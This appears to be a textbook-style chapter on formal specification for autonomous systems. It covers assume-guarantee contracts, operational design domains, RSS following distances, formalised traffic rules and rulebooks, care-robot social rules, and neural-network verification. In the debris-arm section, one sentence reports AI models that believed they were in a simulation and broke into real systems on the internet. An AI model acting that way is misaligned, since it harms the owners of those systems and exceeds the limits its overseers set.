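A robot in a public building has no single obvious user. The company that bought it wants parcels delivered, the people in the lobby want it to keep its distance, and a fire officer wants the exit clear. Whether the robot may stay in the doorway should not depend on the company's preference, and fire regulations may already settle the question. A realizability checker can produce the exact situation in which the rules conflict, which the team can show to all of them before the robot is built. If they still disagree, they need someone with the authority to choose.

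## Stating what the system may assume about its environment

The delivery robot could have met both of its fire-exit rules if the team had assumed that nobody comes near while it blocks the exit. That would have been a bad assumption, but the team needs some assumptions, because no robot can stop in time on every floor and for every person who runs at it. A guarantee therefore has the form A → G, which means that if the environment behaves as A describes, the system behaves as G describes.

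A → G requires nothing of the robot when A is false, so it can permit the robot to make A false instead of achieving G. For example, if A includes "the lobby lights are on" and the robot can operate the lights through the building's control system, it could satisfy A → G by switching them off. Assumptions should concern things that the robot cannot influence, or a separate rule should forbid the robot from making them false.

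### Contracts between parts

Engineers call the pair (A, G) an assume-guarantee contract. They can write one for the whole robot and one for each part, so that separate teams or suppliers can work on the parts. In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), an environment of the contract is anything that satisfies A, and an implementation is any component that satisfies A → G. For the stopping rule, the contracts might be:

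| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The lobby is lit | It reports anyone closer than 2 m within 0.2 s |
| Planning | None | It orders a stop within 0.05 s of a report, and never drives faster than 1 m/s |
| Brakes | The floor is dry and the speed is at most 1 m/s | The robot is at a standstill within 0.25 s of the order |

The three times add up to the half second that the rule allows. Combining the assumptions takes more care. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) sets out the usual method, which treats A and G as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a record of every variable over a whole run. Contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) combine into a contract with

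- guarantee: G₁ ∩ G₂
- assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined system keeps both guarantees. Its surroundings must satisfy both assumptions, except in behaviours that the parts' guarantees already rule out. (This rule works only if each guarantee already has the form "if A, then G".) The brakes depend on a speed limit, but the planner never drives faster than 1 m/s, so nothing outside the robot has to enforce that limit. The contract for the whole robot is then that if the lobby is lit and the floor is dry, the robot stops within half a second.

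A team can use the same algebra to check whether one part can replace another. The new part fits if its contract assumes no more than the old part's contract and guarantees no less. Brakes that also work on wet floors and need only 0.2 s can replace the old ones without anyone redoing the argument about the rest of the robot.

Engineers can also derive the contract for a missing part from the contract for the whole, using an operation called the quotient. Given the contracts for the whole robot, perception and planning, the quotient is the least demanding contract that the brakes could have. A supplier would learn from it that the brakes have 0.25 s and may rely on the speed limit. Pacti, a free software package, computes both combinations and quotients.

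Contracts also help diagnose accidents. In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a contract gets the verdict ACTIVE if its assumptions and guarantees both held, FAIL if only the assumptions held, and IDLE if the assumptions did not hold. If the brakes' contract assumes a dry floor and the robot slides into somebody on a wet one, the verdict on the brakes is IDLE. The brakes did not violate their contract, so the team should ask why the robot was driving on a wet floor.

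These contracts cover only the interactions that somebody thought to write down. If hard braking tips the camera towards the ceiling, perception may miss the next person even though every part passed its own tests. The perception contract should have included an assumption about camera tilt.

### Operational design domains

For vehicles, much of A is specified by the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) divides these conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed things such as road types, junctions and surfaces. Environmental conditions include rain, light, airborne particles and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

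The standard also distinguishes the ODD, which describes the conditions the developer designed the system for, from two other domains. The target operational domain describes the place where the system will work, and the current operational domain describes the conditions around it at this moment. Suppose the delivery robot's ODD includes only dry floors, but its target domain is an office lobby where people track in snow. On a January morning, its current domain includes a puddle.

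ISO accepts that no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything that can occur in the target domain. It therefore asks for objective boundaries and for a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. A limit on rain, for example, should be a rate in millimetres per hour rather than "heavy rain". The fallback needs as much thought as the boundary, because a robot that stops at every puddle could block a fire exit.

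An ODD can be a formula like any other requirement. The robot's might be

indoors ∧ light ≥ 100 lux ∧ slope ≤ 5° ∧ ¬wet_floor

Most people who need to read an ODD would rather not read it as a formula. In April 2025, the automotive standards association ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a common format that lets developers write an ODD as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a simple text format, and convert between the two. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates the YAML into logic. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then checks that the ODD does not contradict itself and that the current conditions lie inside it. On the January morning, the last term of the robot's formula is false, so the second check fails.

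Conditions that the ODD doesn't mention are harder to handle. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD. Restrictive mode treats anything unmentioned as outside the ODD, while permissive mode treats it as inside. If nobody thought of smoke, a robot with a permissive ODD may keep delivering parcels through it. Restrictive mode is safer, but read strictly it would also stop the robot for a harmless change, such as a Christmas tree in the reception area.

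The definitions of "operational domain" and "operational design domain" (ODD) are still unsettled. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) attributes many misunderstandings to earlier ambiguous definitions and proposes a mathematical one. Andreas Richter, an engineering manager at Volkswagen, told an ASAM seminar in 2026 that the industry is not always clear on what "ODD" means, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the ODD of a whole vehicle may not match the range of images used to train its perception software.

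Even a perfect ODD would be only part of A. It can specify that other cars are on the road, but ISO leaves the behavior of those cars to test scenarios. A guarantee against collisions needs assumptions about that behavior too.

### Deriving a following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can be guaranteed to avoid every accident. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway, for example, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee only that the car never causes an accident.

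The simplest case has one car following another in a single lane, with neither reversing. The rear car should keep far enough back to stop safely if the front car brakes hard. Four numbers define the worst case:

- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car accelerates during that time.
- b_r is the least braking that the rear car then achieves.
- b_f is the most braking that the front car achieves.

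A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v needs v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). The front car therefore covers v_f²/(2b_f). During its response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and speeds up to v_r + aρ. It then needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) to stop. The gap at the start must make up the difference:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

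or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during it, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car then reaches 21.5 m/s before it starts to brake.

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Rear car brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, while responding | 10.38 m | 10.38 m |
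| Rear car, while braking | 57.78 m | 92.45 m |
| Front car, while braking | 25.00 m | 25.00 m |
| **Minimum following distance** | **43.16 m** | **77.83 m** |

Both columns use the same formula, but changing one assumption increases the safe distance from about 43 m to about 78 m. If a car keeps the 43 m gap but can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it hits the stopped car in front at about 13 m/s, or 29 mph.

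The guarantee also requires that, when the gap becomes too short, the rear car brakes at b_r or harder, after at most its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap, and every period with an unsafe gap ends, without a collision, in a safe gap or a standstill. So the rear car never hits the one in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same result in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

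*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes RSS as a contract that applies to each vehicle as a black box, which has the advantage that nobody has to model how a human driver or a neural network makes decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that if all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents. In contract terms, each driver's guarantee would then satisfy the next driver's assumption.

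Human drivers, however, have not agreed to this contract. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) note in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but that some on public roads probably can. An ordinary car might therefore brake harder than the 8 m/s² in the example. Raising b_f to 9.8 m/s² adds less than 5 m to the gap. If we assume nothing about the front car's brakes, it might stop instantly, and the gap becomes 68 m. This is still less than the 78 m for a rear car with weak brakes, so in this example it matters more to know the rear car's braking ability than the front car's.

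Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², with the other numbers unchanged. The formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would come to rest well behind the front one. But the rear car is faster at first and closes in by about 2.4 m before it becomes the slower of the two, so with a smaller gap it would hit the front car while both were still moving. The original proof assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but the statement of the result, where an engineer would look for this condition, omits it. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula.

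### Who chooses the numbers

A larger b_f makes the assumption safer but the driving more cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set such values because these values determine what one driver may expect of another. The engineers' association IEEE did part of this work in its standard 2846, published in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour.

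IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the phrase with a pedestrian beside the road. The pedestrian could jump into the traffic at any moment, but human drivers don't expect it, and a car designed to allow for it would have to drive very slowly past every pavement. What counts as reasonable is also a legal question, since RSS began as an interpretation of the duty of care.

The standard leaves the values to developers. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), offers guidance on choosing values, updating them as a scenario unfolds and validating the choice. According to IEEE, the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee overall safety. It also covers only other road users, whereas the assumption that changed the answer from 43 m to 78 m was about the car's own brakes. Two companies could follow the standard and still keep very different distances. Its main benefit is that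 a regulator can ask each company which numbers it chose and why.

### The model and the world

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith raised a more fundamental objection to all such guarantees. A proof of correctness relates a program to a specification, and both depend on somebody's model of the world. Every model leaves things out, or it would be too complicated to use, but the omitted things can still matter when the program acts in the world. No proof can show that the model fits the world, because a proof can only relate one formal description to another. In Smith's example, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 when the moon rose, because its designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon.

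The debris-catching arm from the 2024 workshop's case studies shows the same gap on a smaller scale. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) studied a robot that grips the nozzle of a spent rocket motor and pulls it closer. Two of its requirements were to pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 m and to grip it with a force of 180 N. The robot met both in a simulation of a 500 kg spacecraft and a 9 kg target.

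The team then ran the task on a physical rig, where one industrial arm did the gripping and another moved the target as if it were weightless. Both requirements failed, because the arm's safety mode did not allow so long a pull and the gripper often fell short of 180 N, the most it could produce. Using experiments and similar cases as a guide, the team relaxed the requirements to a pull of 0.2 to 0.5 m and a grip force of 100 to 180 N. In a separate test with the grip deliberately reduced to 40 N, the target slipped.

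Relaxing the requirement after the failed test was reasonable because the original called for the hardware's maximum every time and left no margin. The new lower limit also depends on assumptions, since it comes from trials with one kind of target on one rig. A heavier piece of debris might need a firmer grip.

Another requirement, that the target be motionless before contact, never failed because nobody had set the target moving in either the simulation or the rig. Real debris often tumbles, and Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues note that a deployed system would need some way to tell whether the target is still. The opposite mistake is to treat the real world as a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had told AI models they were in a simulation without internet access when they were connected to the open internet, where they broke into real systems.

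The usual reply to Smith is that people can measure assumptions before deployment and monitor them afterwards. A test on the rig would have revealed the gripper's limits before anyone wrote "180 N". A car can brake gently at intervals to check that its brakes still work as expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI makes proofs easier to produce. The plan includes software that checks whether incoming observations still fit the mathematical model of the environment.

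On this reply, Smith is right about proof, but it does not follow that proofs about models are worthless. Engineers can test an assumption such as "the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s²" against recorded traffic, but they cannot test assumptions that nobody has noticed. Leahy and colleagues say that engineers still lack methods to detect when a model no longer represents the system or its surroundings, and that existing monitors were not designed for this.

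Timing is another difficulty. A car that keeps a 43 m gap and meets ice halfway through an emergency stop may detect the ice at once, but by then it is too close. Always allowing for ice would require a gap that drivers would not tolerate on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues calculated distances for two cars at 25 m/s, where the front car can brake at up to 1 g. If the rear car can count on braking at 0.6 g or more, it needs about 40 m. On ice, where it may manage only 0.05 g, it needs about 695 m.

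Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many "micro-ODDs", each covering a narrow range of braking, slope and other conditions. Within each one, a team can prove that a particular following distance is safe. It remains uncertain whether the car has chosen the right micro-ODD, but the choice can be based on evidence such as maps and weather reports. For example, a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather can switch to the following distance for ice before it reaches the bridge. Koopman and colleagues admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty around, and they leave the mathematics of the choice to future work. But the approach does let the car adjust in time when there is some warning of the danger.

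Some events that could break the assumptions give no warning. A boulder could fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes would, or a lorry could spill its load of slime eels across the road. A team can estimate how often such events happen and state that the guarantee does not cover them.

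## Turning traffic law and social rules into specifications

German traffic law generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. A court can decide after a crash whether a driver did so, but a car's software has to decide at every moment. Somebody must therefore first define which vehicle is "ahead", how far is far enough, and what the car should do when another driver pulls into the gap.

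### The safe-distance rule as a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a 2020 paper from Matthias Althoff's group in Munich, translated this rule and others for German motorways into a temporal logic with time limits. They started from the law, court decisions and lawyers' advice, and restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Then they defined predicates, which are the basic true-or-false statements, and combined them into formulas. The safe-distance rule needs four:

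| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| same_lane | The car and the other vehicle share at least one lane |
| in_front | The other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper |
| cut_in | The other vehicle straddles two lanes, one of them the car's, and is angled towards the car |
| safe_distance | The gap is larger than a braking calculation requires |

With shortened names, the rule is

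G((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3 s](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in)) → safe_distance)

The operator O means "at some moment in the past", here within the last 3 seconds, and P means "at the previous step". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening at the previous step. The rule therefore requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle in front of it in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last 3 seconds.

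The exception applies only when the other vehicle moves in, so a car that itself changes lanes into a short gap violates the rule at once. A driver who keeps drifting over the line and back restarts the 3 seconds each time, which lawmakers presumably did not intend.

The braking calculation resembles the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The researchers assumed that the car responds within 0.3 s and can brake at 10 m/s², and that the car ahead can brake at 10.5 m/s². If both are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), they need a gap of only 11 m, which the rear car covers in less than 0.4 s. If the rear car is travelling at 35 m/s and the car ahead at 25 m/s, the gap must be 42 m. These assumptions are lenient, since people take longer to react and most vehicles are not designed to brake that hard.

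### How often people break the rules

The researchers tested their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long and mostly from drones above German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
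| Do not impede traffic by driving slowly | 99.8% |
| All rules tested | 36.6% |

These violations were spread across many drivers, not concentrated among a few reckless ones. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to about 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so hardly any vehicle broke more than one. Most drivers who followed too closely were not speeding.

Some of the short gaps were probably harmless. In *Non-Compliant Behaviour of Automated Vehicles in a Mixed Traffic Environment*, Mischinger-Rodziewicz, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025) note that drivers often follow closer than the legal minimum distance for a short time, especially when changing lanes, and that this is usually safe because they anticipate what others will do. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, Zöllner (2022) warns that automated cars can disturb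 traffic if their designers ignore such deviations, and uses recorded driving to measure how far people deviate from the rules.

Maierhofer and colleagues reply that automated cars react faster than people, so they can obey the rules without necessarily holding up traffic. That is plausible at a steady speed, where 11 m is enough, but less convincing for a lane change in dense traffic, because the formula allows no time for the car to open up a gap after moving in. The recordings can't show whether the formula is too strict or the drivers are too careless.

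### Words that the law leaves open

The 3 seconds after a cut-in is one of many values that the researchers chose themselves:

| Wording | Chosen meaning |
|---|---|
| Braking "abruptly" on an open road | Slowing by more than 2 m/s² |
| Driving only "slightly" faster than traffic on the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Driving so slowly as to impede traffic | At least 54 km/h below the highest permitted or suggested speed |
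| Being in "congestion" | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |

Other terms are harder to define. Sogokon and colleagues discuss the "reasonable care" that drivers owe to others. Its meaning depends on social norms that may change. Abeywickrama and colleagues use the example of the UK Highway Code's rule for moving back to the left after overtaking: "as soon as you can but do not cut in". The driver must wait long enough to avoid cutting in, but no longer, and the right moment depends on the speeds, the weather and the vehicle behind.

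Lawmakers have good reasons to write this way. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, and a term such as "due care" lets a court consider the ones that mattered. Suppose a car follows a lorry at exactly the minimum distance while a ladder works loose on the lorry's roof. The car satisfies the formula, but a careful driver would drop back. A fixed number may also encourage companies to design cars that operate at the limit. Some standards have no obvious number, and Sogokon and colleagues give the example of aviation requirements that refer to what a pilot with a certain level of skill can do.

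If the designers never decide what "slightly faster" means, the software will still apply some number, set by a line of code or by the training data, where lawyers are unlikely to find it. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, object that many traffic rules are scattered implicitly through a vehicle's software, and argue that developers should state them explicitly in one place. Maierhofer and colleagues add that the law is vague partly because courts often have to judge with little evidence. That reason is weaker for an automated car, because it records its surroundings.

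Numerical rules seem better for designing a car, while judgement seems better for assessing how it drove after an accident. A legislature could use both by treating the number as a minimum standard. Breaking it would count against the company, but meeting it would not prove that the car had driven with due care. The drawback is that a company could not be sure compliance would protect it. Althoff and colleagues hope that operators who comply with the rules can avoid liability claims, but here compliance would only make that more likely.

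### What language models add

Formalising law by hand is slow, and the law differs between countries and changes over time. *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)* (2025) finds that existing efforts typically cover only limited subsets of the rules. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extended the Munich group's work to junctions.

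In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an older model, to translate 20 rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The rules came from German court decisions about one road marking, the solid white line. The best prompt made the model describe the traffic scene before writing any logic, and with it 15 of the 20 translations were correct.

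The model often translated "safe distance" into a predicate called safe_distance and left it undefined. That was arguably right, since the number is not in the text, but a car cannot use an undefined predicate. The model also tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a prohibition with no end, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. It captured many exceptions but did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

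The court decisions include details that a simple formula can miss. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) measures compliance with a solid line as the distance from the vehicle's outer tyre to the line. Under the German decisions, neither a vehicle's body nor its load may overhang a solid centre line, so a lorry could pass the tyre check and still break the rule. However, a properly stowed load may overhang the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic.

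Software driving a car must also work out which provisions apply. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a small language model which features of a traffic scene each one concerned. Before training on a structured list of scene features, the model found 96% of the right features, but only 19% of the features it named were correct. For example, it linked junctions and pedestrian crossings to provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights. After training, it found 95% of the right features, and 76% of those it named were correct.

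The model then derived what a car must and must not do in each scene. On a scale from 0 to 1, its wording overlapped with the researchers' own at 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions. No other method they tried exceeded 0.39. Shared words are a crude measure, because a duty can match almost perfectly and still contain a wrong number or omit an exception.

Jian and colleagues also used their rules to monitor 20 automated driving systems from research institutions in a national competition. Of these systems, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, pedestrians or others with priority. The researchers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving. They suspect that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects, with no record of who has the right of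 way.

People may still write the rules when a language model drives the car. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the Munich safe-distance rule to a language model's driving decisions. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), Dagda, Asodia and colleagues encoded parts of the UK Highway Code by hand and rewarded a driving model for obeying them. Compliance on held-out simulator data rose from 92.9% to 97.6%.

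The same encoded rules supplied both the reward and the score, so the improvement is in how well the car obeys the researchers' interpretation of the Code, which includes some debatable choices. For example, Dagda and colleagues adjust the following distance by multiplying a basic distance by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. If the factor were 1.5 for fog and 2 for a wet road, the car would double its distance on a wet road whether or not there was fog. Multiplying the factors together would triple the distance when both were present, and the Code doesn't settle which method is right.

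### A van beside a solid line

Suppose a parked van blocks most of the lane and the line beside it is solid. The car can't stay clear of the van, stay on its side of the line and make progress all at once. If the specification joins these rules with "and", the car can't satisfy it, and the specification provides no way to tell which violation would be least bad.

At the self-driving company nuTonomy, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a method for such cases, described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit rule, for instance, might measure how long the car spends above the limit. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between some or all of them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule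 on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority.

In a case adapted from their paper, the car has four options:

| Option | Stays blocked | Too close to the van | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wait behind the van | Yes | Yes | No |
| B. Squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | No |
| C. Cross the line to pass | No | No | Yes |
| D. Cross the line and swing wider | No | No | Yes |

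The top priority is not to stay blocked, and the lowest is to keep the path short. The rules about clearance and the line rank between these, and neither has priority over the other. Waiting comes last, because every other option does better on the top rule. C beats D because its path is shorter. But B and C can't be compared, since B is worse on clearance, C is worse on the line, and they do equally well on the only rule that outranks those two.

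Adding one priority settles which rule the car breaks. It squeezes past the van if the line outranks clearance, and crosses the line if clearance ranks higher. Until somebody adds that priority, either choice complies with the rulebook, and the planning software may pick one for reasons unrelated to law or safety. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as useful for details that nobody cares about, but people do care whether a car breaks a traffic law or passes close to a van whose door might open.

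Leaving two rules unordered is different from ranking them equally. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two unordered rules. If a team decides that two rules are equally important, it can add up their violations with weights, but unordered rules have no agreed weights for comparing their violations.

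The top priority in the van example also depends on how "blocked" is defined. A car waiting to turn left blocks the lane too, and the rulebook above would let a driver cross a solid line to overtake it, which one of the German court decisions forbids. A better definition would exclude vehicles that are likely to move soon, but that would require another threshold.

Real cars already make such choices. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Few people would object to the first choice, but the second seems to put comfort above staying out of the oncoming lane.

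Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules and sorted them into seven groups, because the individual rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. They then compared a ranking of five of the groups with people's preferences between pairs of manoeuvres in 92 scenarios. The ranking agreed with the majority 81% of the time, nearly as often as the typical individual did (about 84%).

No single order suited every scenario. When pedestrians walked up close to the car, the standard ranking favoured swerving to keep clear of them, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Even the best order for each scenario, with the most safety-critical rules always on top, reached only 86% agreement. A ranking of these groups evidently does not capture everything people care about.

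### Social rules for a care robot

Robots in people's homes also have to follow rules that no traffic code contains. Researchers call them SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. They usually have a default and a list of exceptions. For a care robot that helps people dress and also answers the door, one might be:

*When the doorbell rings, open the door within 1 minute, unless the user is undressed, in which case ask the visitor to wait, unless the emergency alarm is on, in which case open the door immediately.*

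The first exception protects the user's dignity, and the second lets a paramedic in. If each exception overrides what comes before it, the rule becomes three formulas:

- G((bell ∧ alarm) → open)
- G((bell ∧ ¬alarm ∧ undressed) → ask_to_wait)
- G((bell ∧ ¬alarm ∧ ¬undressed) → F[0,60 s] open)

The second formula has the same fault as the language models' version of the override rule. It requires the robot to ask the visitor to wait but does not forbid it from opening the door while asking. The formulas also do not require the robot to let the waiting visitor in once the user is dressed.

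Suppose somebody adds a privacy rule, "While the user is undressed, keep the door closed", or G(undressed → ¬open). The two rules conflict if the bell rings while the alarm is on and the user is undressed. A simple satisfiability check would miss this conflict. Tools built for SLEEC rules, such as SLEECVAL and LEGOS-SLEEC, look for situations that trigger incompatible duties and for rules that others make redundant. The likely repair is to add "unless the emergency alarm is on" to the privacy rule.

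These tools can't establish whether a particular user would rather wait for help than have a stranger see them undressed, or that some users want only a woman to come in while they dress. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who discuss SLEEC rules for emergency robots, argue that teams should build the rules in during design rather than add them later, and should allow for differences between people and situations.

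### Who chooses the numbers and priorities

At present, the people who write the formulas make most of these choices. Researchers set the 3 seconds for a cut-in, and in Censi and colleagues' scheme developers resolve whatever the rulebook leaves open. Engineers know what a car can do, but their employers have interests of their own. One of Censi and colleagues' example rulebooks puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause. If there is an obstacle ahead and an oncoming vehicle in the next lane, the car hits the obstacle. That may often be the safer choice too, but the ranking is based on blame rather than harm. Critics have made the same complaint about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, according to Sogokon and colleagues.

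Censi and colleagues say that priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public discussion. They don't explain who would take part or how, but they prove that adding a priority between two unranked rules, or adding a new rule below all the others, never reverses a preference the rulebook has already settled. A parliament could therefore rank the rules that matter most to the public, a region could add its local rules, and a company could fill in the rest without overriding either. A regulator could check for overrides before approving a new type of vehicle.

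The regulator would also have to control how companies measure violations, because a company could keep the official ranking and still change what its cars do by redefining a rule. Chang and colleagues tried changing the rule about staying on the correct side of the road so that it checked only the centre of the car instead of the whole vehicle. The preferred manoeuvre changed in 69 comparisons, even though the priorities stayed the same.

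A regulator could consult the public more directly by using Chang and colleagues' method for learning priorities from people's preferences, asking people whether a car should squeeze past the van or cross the line. But if most annotators accept a car passing 50 cm from a pedestrian, the regulator still learns little about whether 50 cm is enough for the people at risk, such as somebody with a white cane who can't see the car coming. Blind pedestrians would be a small minority in any random sample, so a consultation on that threshold would have to seek them out and report their answers separately.

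## Specifying perception and other learned components

A regulator can require a car to stay 50 cm or 2 m away from pedestrians, but the car can keep its distance only from pedestrians its software detects. The delivery robot's stopping rule has the same problem. A 640-by-480-pixel color camera image consists of 921,600 numbers, and nobody knows how to write a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when the image shows a person.

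Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks the same question about vehicles: "How do you specify 'a car'?" Requirements on a network's inner workings are no easier to write. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that a network has an enormous number of possible internal states, with no known direct connection to an answer such as "pedestrian". Engineers therefore specify something else that they can write down.

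### Small changes to an image

Researchers often use local robustness, which requires that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. For one particular image x, the requirement is

∀x′ (‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε → label(x′) = label(x))

Here x′ is any altered version of the image, ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any of its pixel values, and ε is the limit on that change. The property matters because networks can misclassify altered images. In one of Seshia's examples, a network labels an altered picture of a street sign as a bird house.

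The robustness formula only compares the network's answer for an image x with its answers for similar images. It does not refer to people, so a detector that always reports an empty pavement satisfies it. If a network misses a child in x, robustness at x guarantees that it also misses the child in every image close to x.

The guarantee also covers very little. A common value of ε is 1/255, one step on a 256-level brightness scale. If the child moves 10 cm to the left, many pixels change by far more than that, although the meaning of the scene stays the same. Seshia therefore suggests changing features of the scene, such as a car's position, and using a graphics program to draw the resulting images. A limit on those changes is easier to interpret, but the guarantee then covers only scenes that the program can draw.

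Training a network to be provably robust can also reduce its accuracy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks that classify small photographs. One trained to withstand changes of 2/255 classified 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66%. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

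### Networks with meaningful inputs

Engineers can write ordinary requirements for learned components that receive a few physical quantities instead of an image. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a table of over 2 GB that listed the best manoeuvre for each situation, and they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers and scores five possible instructions, such as "strong right", and the system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

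One requirement is that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise "strong right". *Reluplex* (2017) makes this exact for one of the networks:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 250 to 400 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | 11° to 23° to the left |
| Its heading | Opposite to one's own, to within 0.3° |
| One's own speed | 100 to 400 feet per second |
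| Its speed | 0 to 400 feet per second |

"Strong right" must have the lowest score for every combination of values in these ranges. There are infinitely many combinations, so testing cannot cover them all.

A proof is possible because of how the networks are built. Each has 300 ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Once we fix which nodes pass their number on, the rest is linear arithmetic. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

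A toy network from the *Reluplex* paper shows how a verifier gets round this. The network adds the outputs of two nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the requirement. The verifier therefore considers x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. The second node is 0 in the first case and the first node is 0 in the second, so the sum is at most 1 in both, which proves the requirement. In the real networks, splitting about 10% of the nodes in this way was often enough to settle all the others.

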